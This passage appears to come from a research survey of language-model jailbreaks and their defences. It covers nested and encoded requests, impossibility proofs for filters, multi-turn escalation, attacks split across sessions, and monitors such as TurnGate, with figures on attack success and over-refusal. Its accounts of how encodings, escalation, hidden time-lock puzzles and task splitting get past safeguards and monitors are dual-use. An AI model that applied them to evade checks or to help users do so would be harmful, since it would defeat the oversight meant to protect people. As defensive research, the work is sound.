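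Harder codes did not always help the attacker, because a request is useless if the model can't decode it. When the pictures contained Welsh or Tamil, the models correctly interpreted fewer than 3% of the instructions, and attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the English versions.

Broomfield and colleagues then built a guard that needs no training. The model rewrites the input as a plain English instruction and responds to the rewritten version. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise the model answers the original. Against the two strongest image attacks on GPT-4o, the guard cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used system from Nvidia, cut the success rate to 7% but refused 42% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were in the same image formats as the attacks,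 which makes this a fairer test of over-refusal than most.

GPT-4o both rewrote the request and refused it here. It could already decode the images and had been trained to refuse what they contained. The attack worked because nothing made the model decode the images before deciding whether to refuse, which makes this one of the clearest cases of an inference gap in the literature.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also restates the request, but checks what gets lost. It targets harm that emerges only when someone reads several parts of a prompt together. The system breaks the prompt into labelled blocks, rebuilds the request from the blocks alone, and compares the result with the original. If the harm depended on how the parts fit together, the rebuilt request tends to be vaguer or weaker, and the system blocks the prompt. A separate audit checks the original for harmful meaning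 and can block the prompt on its own.

The two branches were tested on CodeAttack, a set of prompts that hold the pieces of a harmful request in a program's data structures. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time with the structural comparison alone and 8.7% of the time with the audit alone. These rates may be too low, since the undefended model's published overall rate is 15.2%, while its rates for the five categories average about 24%. But the gap between the branches is large, and on the hardest category the full system cut the success rate from 96.9% to 0.2%.

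By contrast, the structural comparison made almost no difference to fluent role-play. The "Do Anything Now" prompts succeeded 42.8% of the time without a defence and 42.3% with the comparison. Adding the audit lowered the rate to 24.9%. These prompts survive being taken apart and rebuilt because their parts already form a coherent request.

The structural branch detects only that it cannot restate the prompt faithfully. It does not identify the harm, and a complicated harmless program could cause the same failure. Yin and colleagues report false positive rates of about 2%, measured on everyday instructions and on harmless questions that sound suspicious. Neither set was designed to provide matched controls for CodeAttack. An evolutionary search that adapted its prompts to the whole system still succeeded on 22% of harmful goals.

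### General models, specialised detectors and time to reason

If recognising nested harm takes the same skills as doing the outer task, a general model should judge prompts better than a small detector trained only on earlier attacks. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* by comparing five detectors on the market with six general models on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. They simply asked the general models whether each prompt was harmful.

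GPT-4 had the best overall score, and all six general models outscored all five detectors. Some detectors had learned to recognize the style of jailbreaks rather than harmful content. They flagged elaborate jailbreaks but missed harmful requests written plainly or in a simple encoding such as base64.

The headings for plain and disguised prompts appear to be swapped in the main results table, because the rates under "adversarial" match the averages that Mariaccia and colleagues give elsewhere for plain prompts. If so, LLM Guard caught 0.2% of plain harmful prompts and 79.9% of jailbreaks, and it and two other detectors beat two of the general models, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large, on jailbreaks. The evidence that general models outperform detectors is therefore stronger for plain requests than for disguised ones. The two groups also overlap, since the best detector was GPT-3.5 with a detailed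 prompt, and newer guards such as Qwen3Guard are general models with extra training.

Models sometimes answered prompts that they could recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had labelled harmful when asked about them separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Such models need a way to act on their own judgement more than they need further examples of harm.

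More time to reason might help models resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering, without training them against the attacks. Many of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to make the model answer 42. On tasks like this, the attack's success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In some cases it rose first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning even to follow what the attacker wants.

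Results differed for misuse prompts, which ask for harmful help. An attacking program kept finding wordings that the model could answer without clearly violating the policy, and extra reasoning did not reliably stop it. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the policy, noting that human graders also disagreed about whether some answers gave real help or only general information. They list knowing the rules and being able to apply them to unfamiliar cases as separate requirements, and their evidence is that reasoning helps with the second. None of these tasks was designed to test nesting, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. Still, a nested request resembles the arithmetic problems if its inner task is plainly forbidden, and the misuse prompts if its inner task is borderline.

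### Arguments from programs and codes

The experiments show defences failing less often, but they can't show whether any defence could stop every nested task. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no defence can if it has to judge text by its meaning. Two of their arguments are about single texts. The third is about combining permitted answers, so it belongs with split tasks.

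One argument starts from Rice's theorem in the theory of computation. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Producing something harmful is one such behavior. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can correctly judge all prompts.

The theorem assumes programs that can be arbitrarily long and use unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real prompts and computers, which are finite. They point instead to virus detection, where judging what a hostile program will do remains difficult in practice.

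Their other argument does cover bounded text. It concerns filters that read only a model's output, and it needs three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the recipient knows how to decode it.
- The filter doesn't know which codes the recipient knows.

Suppose the crossword assistant can output only two words, "haven", which wins the prize, and "table", which is harmless. A reader asks it to swap the two words in its answers, and it gives the answer to clue 17 as "table". From this word alone, the filter cannot tell whether the reply is harmless or is the prize word in code. Under the second assumption, the filter must block "table" if the reader knows the code, and under the third, it can never rule out that the reader does. So it has to block both words. If it allows "table", it has to allow "haven"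 too.

The general proof uses the same argument on a larger scale. Let P be the set of permitted outputs among all texts up to some length. If P contains some of these texts but not all, some reversible code turns forbidden texts into permitted ones. Every permitted text could then be an encoded forbidden one, which contradicts its being permitted. P must therefore contain either none of the texts or all of them.

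A filter that reads only outputs lacks the code here. It cannot determine from the output alone whether the model was using one, though the reader's request would reveal this.

### Filters that run faster than the model

A filter that reads the whole prompt has all the information but may not have enough time to use it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this as a theorem using time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a long and roughly predictable amount of computation to solve. One known design requires squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number each time. Nobody has found a shortcut that works without knowing the large number's prime factors.

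Their construction hides a puzzle inside innocent text. Anyone who writes a prompt often chooses between words that would do equally well. The attacker makes these choices according to the digits of a puzzle, so the prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and finds a harmful instruction. A filter with much less time can't solve the puzzle or even tell that the prompt contains one.

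The main theorem depends on the following assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers believe this but have not proved it.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's developer can try out prompts on the model, but the filter cannot read the model's weights or internal workings in use.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle among them.

The theorem then shows that some model exists for which no such filter works. It doesn't show that current models behave this way, and Ball and colleagues describe the model they construct as contrived. But they say that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

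Two further theorems remove the speed limit and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means any practical one. They rely on more standard cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker can use to encrypt requests.

Another theorem concerns filters that read the prompt and the answer together. Ball and colleagues, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, construct a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This requires a kind of harm that is hard to judge from the answer itself, and their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter would be simple to build if a reader could easily recognise the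 harm.

### What a check can recover

The proofs leave developers several ways out, because each one denies the filter something that it could have in practice.

The argument from Rice's theorem is weaker when inputs are finite. If a model completes an outer task in T steps, a check can repeat those steps and read the result in about T steps, which is possible but doubles the computation. This works less well when the answer is a program, because a model can write code without running it, and it may be hard to predict what the code will do.

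The model must also decode a hidden request before it can answer it. In the crossword example, the assistant has to find the prize word before it can complete the program. Checking for harm is easier at that point than when only the incoming prompt is available. Answer-Then-Check training puts the check there, as does a guard that waits for the answer. Ball and colleagues' main theorem avoids this objection by assuming that the filter has much less time to run than the model. The assumption is plausible because many real guards are smaller and faster than the models they protect, but it reflects a choice to limit what guards cost to run.

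A check that reads the request and the answer together also handles the two-word example, because its input includes both "table" and the instruction to swap the words. Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for similar reasons, after finding that a guard that judged outputs alone could miss answers whose meaning depended on the question. Their full system adds linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Ball and colleagues' theorems on prompt filters do not cover this kind of defence, because they assume the filter has no access to the model's internals. In more than 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks, Cunningham and colleagues' system gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful questions. It refused 0.05% of production traffic.

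This reply is weaker when the answer is encrypted. A user could supply a key that lets the model encrypt its answer but doesn't let the guard decrypt it. The guard would then detect the encryption but couldn't check the content. It could refuse all requests for encrypted answers, but that would also turn away people with honest reasons for wanting them. Alternatively, the developer could check the draft before the model encrypts it.

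Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence and judgement cannot be separated, so no outside filter can make a model safe. Although their paper is about the limits of safeguards, their conclusion supports training the model itself, because a model that can solve the puzzle also has the computing power to examine what it finds.

### How far training narrows the gap

If nesting works because the model fails to recognize the harmful task inside the prompt, a guard that reads the finished answer should do well against it without special training. Cao and colleagues' results for Llama Guard fit this prediction. ReNeLLM succeeded against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B 91% of the time, but 9% of the time when Llama Guard read both the disguised prompt and the reply. The same guard let through 64% of PAIR prompts that had worked on another model. Using Llama Guard to grade these results may overstate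 its performance, but the HarmBench classifier gave the same pattern, with rates of 4% for ReNeLLM and 27% for PAIR.

Training can teach the model itself to recognise a harmful prompt. Cao and colleagues also trained a version with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for keeping both the hidden summary and the final answer safe. ReNeLLM then succeeded 8% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3% against Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard supplied both the reward and the grade, so the HarmBench classifier's figures of 3% and 0.6% are a useful check. The summaries also became almost entirely safe under the attacks tested, so the model apparently no longer needed to write a harmful draft before recognising what a prompt was for.

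For nested tasks that end in a plainly harmful answer, most of the weakness is an inference gap, which training can narrow considerably. The training has to change the point at which the model decides whether to refuse; adding refusals in the old format achieves much less. The evidence comes mainly from small models and one adaptive nesting attack, so a different attack could do better. No experiment comes close to guaranteeing that the training works for every outer task someone could invent.

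Unwrapping a nested task can't settle whether the inner task is harmful. If someone hides a request for a five-letter word meaning "harbour" inside three layers of code, an assistant that works through all three is left with the same request as if the person had asked openly, and it knows no more about who is asking.

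## Harm built up over the turns of one conversation

Earlier messages in a conversation can give an assistant a reason to refuse a request that looks harmless on its own. For example, a reader might ask for a five-letter word meaning "harbour" ten minutes after asking about the crossword prize. A multi-turn attack succeeds when the model or filter doesn't have that earlier evidence or fails to use it.

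### Escalating and splitting

Studies of multi-turn attacks often merge two different things, one of which is gradual escalation. A reader might ask the crossword assistant how setters write clues, then ask for words about ships and shelter, then ask which of those words it would put in the bottom row of the grid. The reader's last message doesn't mention clue 17 or the prize, but the assistant's answer to it is the prize word.

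The other is splitting a task over several turns. A reader asks for the answers to five other clues, which the assistant is allowed to give. Each answer crosses clue 17 at a different square, so together they give all five letters of the prize word. The reader never asks for that word, and none of the answers contains it.

Definitions in the literature often fit only escalation. In *D-Judge* (2026), the intermediate exchanges of a multi-turn jailbreak may each look harmless, and the final answer contains the harmful content. *SafeDream* (2026) places the point of failure at the first turn where most of a set of safety classifiers flag the model's answer. With the crossing clues, that turn never comes. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, use a definition that covers both cases:

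$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

Here x_t is the conversation up to turn t, including any answer the model has drafted but not sent, and g is the attacker's goal. Suff equals 1 when the conversation contains enough for a capable person to achieve g. So t* is the first turn at which the answers together provide enough to achieve g, even if no single answer is harmful.

A guard that reads only the latest answer could catch the escalating reader, because that answer contains the prize word, but it would find nothing wrong with the crossing clues. A guard that reads only the latest message could miss both. The whole conversation contains the evidence in both cases, but that evidence may not be conclusive, since honest solvers ask for crossing clues too.

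A chat model normally receives the whole conversation each time it answers, so a multi-turn attack is mostly a coverage gap or an inference gap for the model, and training might narrow it. The same attack is an information gap for a filter that reads one message at a time.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) survey these attacks in *SoK* and sort them by how the attacker organises the harmful aim, for example by escalating a dialogue or by refining a strategy after each reply. They argue that this organisation determines whether a defender has to read one turn, one session or several linked sessions to detect the aim, and they call safety checks on single turns structurally insufficient. In their experiments, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the conversation than on its length or the number of queries. Extra turns also give an attacker extra tries. *MT-JailBench*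 (2026) warns that one attack may outperform another simply because it had a larger search budget, so success rates from different studies are hard to compare.

### Human attackers in 2024

By 2024, several defences had cut the success rates of automated single-turn attacks to single digits. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human attackers chat with four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B and try to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each behaviour, for at most 30 minutes each and without seeing one another's attempts. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the results.

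The human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time. Against a defence called CYGNET, they succeeded on 70.4% of the behaviours, although every attack in its developers' own paper had failed. On the other three defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, even though the combination counted as successful if any of the six worked. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

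The extra turns may not explain the whole difference, because the study compared people who had many turns with programs that had one, and it included no group of people restricted to a single message. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks needed more than one turn, but human ingenuity could still account for a good part of the gap. Some of the attackers' tactics, such as disguising the text of a request, also work in a single message. Li, Han and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated rates. Their result still showed that a model with a low attack success rate on automated single-turn tests could be vulnerable to a person who had many turns.

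The successful attacks became a public dataset of 537 conversations, which is small for training or testing. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger one by machine. They fine-tuned language models to write attacks of two to six messages, tried the attacks on several target models, and kept those that worked. When the targets or graders disagreed about an attack, another model rewrote it. They then trained the next round of attack-writing models on the successful attacks. The final dataset has 10,389 attacks covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. Its success rate was higher than the next-best dataset's by 54.0 percentage points on a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 and by 34.6 points on GPT-4.1-mini.

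Part of that advantage comes from selection, because the attacks in the dataset were chosen for having worked on other models. Some categories of request that look harmless in a single message became much more effective when spread over several messages. Safety data that concentrates on the topics where single requests look most harmful could include few examples of those categories.

### How a hardened model represents an escalating conversation

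Circuit breakers, one of the defences that the human attackers defeated, fine-tune a model so that its internal representations of harmful text point in a different direction from the original model's. This disrupts a harmful answer as the model writes it. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method fails against Crescendo, an escalation attack that builds each message on the model's earlier answers. An automated version of Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers. In tests by the method's developers, single-turn attacks absent from the training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average.

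The researchers trained a small classifier, using only single-turn exchanges, to tell the hardened model's representations of harmful answers from those of harmless ones. It labelled 99.9% of new single-turn examples correctly. They then fed the model the final, harmful answer from an escalating conversation, preceded by only the last exchange, then by the last two, and so on up to the full conversation.

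The classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful as the model was given more of the conversation. The drop was usually sharpest when the second exchange was added. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the representations shifted back towards the harmful group. The answer's wording was identical throughout, so only the text before it can explain the change.

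In a further test, pasting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly the same results. The division into turns therefore seems to matter less than the content of the earlier text. If so, escalation resembles the disguises that refusal training handles fairly well, with an innocent conversation hiding the harmful request. The defence was trained on single exchanges, and an escalating conversation is far from them in the model's internal space.

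The evidence for this is thin, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues analysed only five conversations in depth. They carried out those attacks by hand because automatic graders did not always agree with them about what counted as a success. The same doubt about grading applies to the 54.2% figure. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the shift in representations may explain why the model complies, but their experiments don't establish that it is the cause.

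### Refusal training on conversations

If the weakness is mainly a coverage gap, training on escalating conversations should reduce it. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *TRACE*. They ran five automated attacks to collect 4,000 adversarial conversations, and added 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones about sensitive topics. They cut every conversation after each user message and made each piece a separate training example. The model therefore saw the same attack several times, with a helpful answer while the requests were still harmless and a refusal once they became harmful.

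TRACE also teaches the model to write an assessment before each answer, in four steps:

1. List any signs of manipulation in the conversation, such as gradual escalation or task-splitting.
2. Make the case for a harmless reading of the user's intent and for a harmful one, and score both.
3. Give the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. Answer fully, answer with limits or refuse, according to the score.

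The model first learns by imitation. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct scores, correctly listed signs and answers that suit the situation. Underrating the risk by one point is penalized twice as heavily as overrating it by one.

The table compares TRACE with three other trained defences. X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard were trained on multi-turn attacks paired with safe answers, without any written assessment of the conversation. STAIR was trained to reason about safety, but on individual prompts. The attack columns give success rates over 120 harmful behaviours. TRACE's training did not include the FITD and AMA attacks. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding PHTest prompts that the model fully answered.

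| Defence | Five attacks in TRACE's training (average) | FITD | AMA | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 80.8% | 48.3% | 93.2% |
| X-Guard | 50.0% | 37.5% | 23.3% | 83.3% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.3% | 47.5% | 28.3% | 71.1% |
| STAIR | 35.2% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 44.1% |
| TRACE, imitation only | 27.8% | 35.0% | 29.2% | 85.8% |
| TRACE, full training | 12.5% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 93.0% |

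Multi-turn data clearly helped, including on the two new attacks, but how much depends on the comparison. On AMA, the fully trained TRACE model complied on 23 of the 120 behaviours and STAIR on 24, so STAIR did practically as well despite being trained on single prompts. TRACE was much more useful, though. It answered harmless prompts about as often as the undefended model did, while STAIR left more than half of them without a full answer.

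Collecting conversations and attaching refusals to them was not enough for strong protection. X-Guard comes from the team behind X-Teaming, one of the five attacks, yet X-Teaming succeeded against it 58.3% of the time. Another attack, ICON, succeeded against Red-Queen-Guard 80.0% of the time. The team behind Red-Queen-Guard also produced a dataset that puts 1,400 harmful requests into 40 conversation templates, and Song and colleagues count only 656 distinct aims in it. Training on such repetitive conversations might well leave gaps. Even TRACE's imitation stage did no better than X-Guard on the two new attacks combined, so reinforcement learning seems to have been important for handling unfamiliar conversations.

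The same recipe lowered the average success rate of the seven attacks on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. It also slows responses, because the model writes about 250 extra tokens per turn in an ordinary conversation and about 520 under attack. An attacker who knows the format of the written assessment might try to manipulate it, a risk that Miah and colleagues acknowledge but did not test.

The graders in these tests examined answers turn by turn, so an attack generally succeeded by obtaining a harmful answer at some turn. The results are therefore good evidence about escalation but poor evidence about splits like the crossing clues. The harmless test sets are also limited, because they consist of single prompts. TRACE rarely detected signs of manipulation in ordinary conversations, but those were on innocuous topics, so we still don't know how often it would wrongly refuse a nurse or a security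 engineer in the eighth turn of a technical discussion. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) notes that researchers usually report overall refusal rates and do not examine how wrongful refusals develop over a conversation.

### Splitting a request in plain view

Spreading a task over several turns does not always help the attacker. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real cybersecurity questions from a public forum, which three experts had sorted into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. In one experiment, the models received 75 of the questions directly and then again within a scripted dialogue. The dialogue contained the original question, an explanation, a discussion of feasibility and a limited demonstration of the technique, and ended with a request for another version.

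The models complied with 74.2% of the direct requests and 57.2% of those at the end of the dialogue. When the last message said that the demonstration had not worked, compliance was 60.3%. Compliance varied widely between models. The table shows how many requests out of 75 each model complied with, and how many the provider's safeguards blocked before the model answered.

| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied after the dialogue | Blocked by the provider when asked directly |
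|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 37 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 20 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 46 | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 57 | 51 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 46 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 46 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 59 | 19 |

Three models account for almost all of the fall, while Terra and Sol became more compliant. Provider blocks, shown in the last column, may explain these two exceptions. Terra and Sol were the only models whose provider blocked any direct requests, and it blocked none of the dialogues. Sol complied with 15 more requests after the dialogue, but 19 of its direct requests had been blocked. The two models may have been no more willing to comply than before, and a filter that caught the direct question may have missed it inside a conversation. This explanation is a guess, because Yang and colleagues could not observe the providers'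 safeguards.

The lower compliance is encouraging for defenders, but it is limited evidence that models can detect hidden intent. The original question stayed visible in the dialogue, so the models never had to work out the aim from scattered pieces. The scripts were also fixed, whereas an attacker would adapt after a refusal. The extra caution was only partly selective, since compliance fell from 51% to 32% for high-risk requests and from 99.5% to 90% for benign ones. More than half of the new refusals referred to earlier parts of the dialogue, compared with about 5% of the answers that stayed compliant, which suggests that the models were at least responding to the history.

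Another experiment in the same study tested whether earlier agreement, which escalation depends on, makes a model more compliant. The researchers forged a history in which the assistant had either refused or accepted the same ambiguous request twice, then repeated the request. Compliance was 57.8% after forged refusals and 81.0% after forged acceptances, compared with 75.3% with no history. In a smaller set of repeated runs, forged refusals again lowered compliance, but forged acceptances did not raise it above the rate with no history. An early refusal therefore seems to make later refusals more likely, while this study gives weaker evidence that earlier agreement increases compliance.

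### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have another system monitor the conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, introduced a dataset called DecomposedHarm for this purpose. Its 4,634 tasks cover work by AI agents, image generation and question answering, and each has a version split into harmless-looking steps. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

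The proposed monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt. Each time a new step arrives, it judges all the steps so far together. It stopped 93% of the attacks, did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It remained effective when attackers mixed in many unrelated tasks. The paper concludes that defending against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

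Later tests with harder material were less encouraging. For *One Turn Too Late*, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. In the harmful ones, an automated attacker broke a forbidden goal into innocent-looking questions and changed direction when an answer didn't help. In the harmless ones, users also gathered information over many turns and used similar technical vocabulary, but for a safe purpose. The harmless dialogues are closer to matched controls than most test sets, although the users were not seeking the same capability as the attackers.

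The researchers then trained a monitor, TurnGate, from the small model Qwen3-4B. TurnGate reads the conversation and the model's drafted answer, then passes or blocks the answer before the user receives it. It checks the draft because the same question may be safe if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it supplies the missing detail. During training, TurnGate loses reward for blocking a harmless conversation, for blocking too early in a harmful one and for letting the decisive answer through.

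| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at the decisive turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.3% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Sequential monitor, using GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on labels for whole dialogues | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

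Llama Guard caught almost none of the harmful dialogues even though it received the whole conversation, so having the evidence is not enough. The sequential monitor here, which follows the DecomposedHarm design and uses a much stronger model, missed two fifths of the harmful dialogues and blocked a third of the harmless ones. Training on whole-dialogue labels produced the fewest misses, but mainly by blocking a large share of all dialogues, including harmless ones.

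TurnGate has the best balance, though it wrongly blocked about one harmless dialogue in six. The rate should be much lower on everyday traffic, because few people ask a long series of questions about reactive chemicals, but one in six is a heavy burden for those who do. The results also don't show that reading the drafted answers explains TurnGate's advantage. An untrained GPT-5.2 monitor that also read the answers missed 78.7% of the harmful dialogues, nearly twice as many as the sequential monitor, which reads only the questions. The detailed training labels may have mattered more.

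Two further tests show the limits of this protection. When the attacker could respond to TurnGate's blocks, the attack success rate was 26% after one round of five attempts and nearly 68% after five rounds, though other defences did worse. TurnGate also lost much of its accuracy outside the subject it was trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity dialogues, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. On chemistry dialogues, training on cybersecurity instead of chemistry raised misses from 11.8% to 41.2% and cut the share of harmless dialogues that passed from 97.4% to 73.9%. Shen and colleagues call this degradation moderate, but it looks more like a substantial coverage gap, this time in the monitor.

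Other designs may transfer better. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a detector that encodes each turn separately and combines the results, which takes less compute than processing the conversation as one long text. It outperformed several baselines, including Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations unlike those in its training data. The paper lists handling attackers who adapt and further reducing false positives as future work.

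### Locating the harmful moment

A monitor may correctly flag a conversation as harmful but do so at the wrong time. A warning is of limited use if an AI agent has already sent stolen data. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) therefore measured timing as well as detection. They used a language model to turn 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences from DecomposedHarm into full records of an agent working with simulated tools.

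For each harmful record, they marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A first alarm counts as well timed if it falls inside the window, early if it comes before, and late if it comes after. In one record, the window runs from message 25, where the agent commits to sending a phishing email, to message 68, where it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker.

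The table gives results for five of the monitors, all running on the same Gemma 4 model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful record gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other columns show results with false alarms limited to at most 10% of harmless records.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful records flagged | First alarm inside the window |
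|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message only | 0.90 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole record, judging the overall intent | 0.96 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole record, judging the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that another step extracts from the record | 0.95 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| User and tool messages so far, with a DecomposedHarm prompt | 0.95 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The monitor that read only the agent's current message did surprisingly well, given that each step in this type of attack is supposed to look innocent. Many steps evidently do not, at least once the agent starts acting on them. The agent's message can also restate its earlier actions, which gives the monitor some of the history. Reading the whole record still reduced the share of missed attacks from about 22% to 4%. An attack split into steps that are all truly ordinary would probably be harder to detect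 than this dataset suggests.

The best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window on only half of the harmful records. Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early, usually on preparatory steps. The researchers inspected 21 early alarms, and only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the record. Counting alarms up to four messages before the window as correct raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. An operator whose main concern is stopping attacks can tolerate these early alarms.

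The labels are also imprecise. A language model decided where each window opened, and in a check on 40 records, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, so real conversations could be easier or harder to judge. The timing scores are slightly too high because the researchers used the test data to pick the best alarm threshold. With a threshold fixed in advance, the Gemma monitors' scores fell by about 12 points on average.

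Early alarms matter more when the harm would never have happened. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful records and changed the copies so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most of the models tested, far above the 10% limit for false alarms. The monitor that judged overall intent often rated the refusal as highly suspicious. Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on its purpose. A company that wants to know who is asking for harmful things might welcome it, but a system that ends the conversation would penalize the user for a request the model had already refused.

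Early alarms would be less disruptive if the response were gentler. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) can advise the model to add a safety note, ask what the user is trying to do, steer towards another goal or refuse. Asking helps an honest crossword solver who can explain why they want the crossing clues. But a contestant could lie, and the monitor would then have to judge the explanation too.

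All these monitors work only if the provider keeps a record of the full conversation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studied picture stories that are hateful as a whole although each image looks innocent. A monitor that judged all the requests so far before each new image caught most of the hateful stories with very few false alarms. But if an attacker starts a new conversation for each picture, no session contains the whole story.

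## Harmful tasks split into separately harmless requests

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can at least detect that a reader has asked about all five clues that cross clue 17. If the reader asks about each clue in a new conversation, every conversation contains just one ordinary crossword question and one correct answer. The reader can then copy the answers into the grid and get the prize word, even though the assistant never wrote it.

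This is a decomposition attack. The harmful task needs a set of parts, each part is acceptable to supply, and the harm lies in the whole. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues call such requests "mosaic prompts" and write the forbidden result w as

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)$$

Here e₁ to eₙ are the parts, and S is the structure that joins them. In the crossword, the parts are the five answers, and the structure is the grid, which shows the reader the letter to take from each answer. A single-request check is applied to one part at a time, and its input does not include S. The tasks in DecomposedHarm have the same form, but there the monitor received all the steps in order.

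Glukhov and colleagues note that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being. Several robots can together poison a person if each does something that seems innocent to it. One robot might prepare a drink without knowing who will drink it, and another might serve it without knowing what is in it.

The parts of a split task need not resemble one another. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of a robotics project whose builder asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The wording of these questions doesn't show that they belong to the same project.

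### No mistake by the model's own rules

An assistant that answers a crossing clue in a crossword does what its developer wants, unlike a jailbroken model. Adversarial training therefore has no bad response to correct, and adding a refusal for that clue would train the model to turn away honest solvers.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) explains this difference by what the attacker wants. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something forbidden, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers make the attacker better informed. An escalating conversation is an attack by a security adversary, because it ends with the model writing the harmful content. An inferential adversary can succeed even if every output passes a filter.

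They compare the problem with an older one in data privacy. Organisations used to anonymise records by removing names and other direct identifiers. Researchers then showed that the remaining details, taken together, could still identify a person, especially to someone with outside information.

### Measuring what leaks

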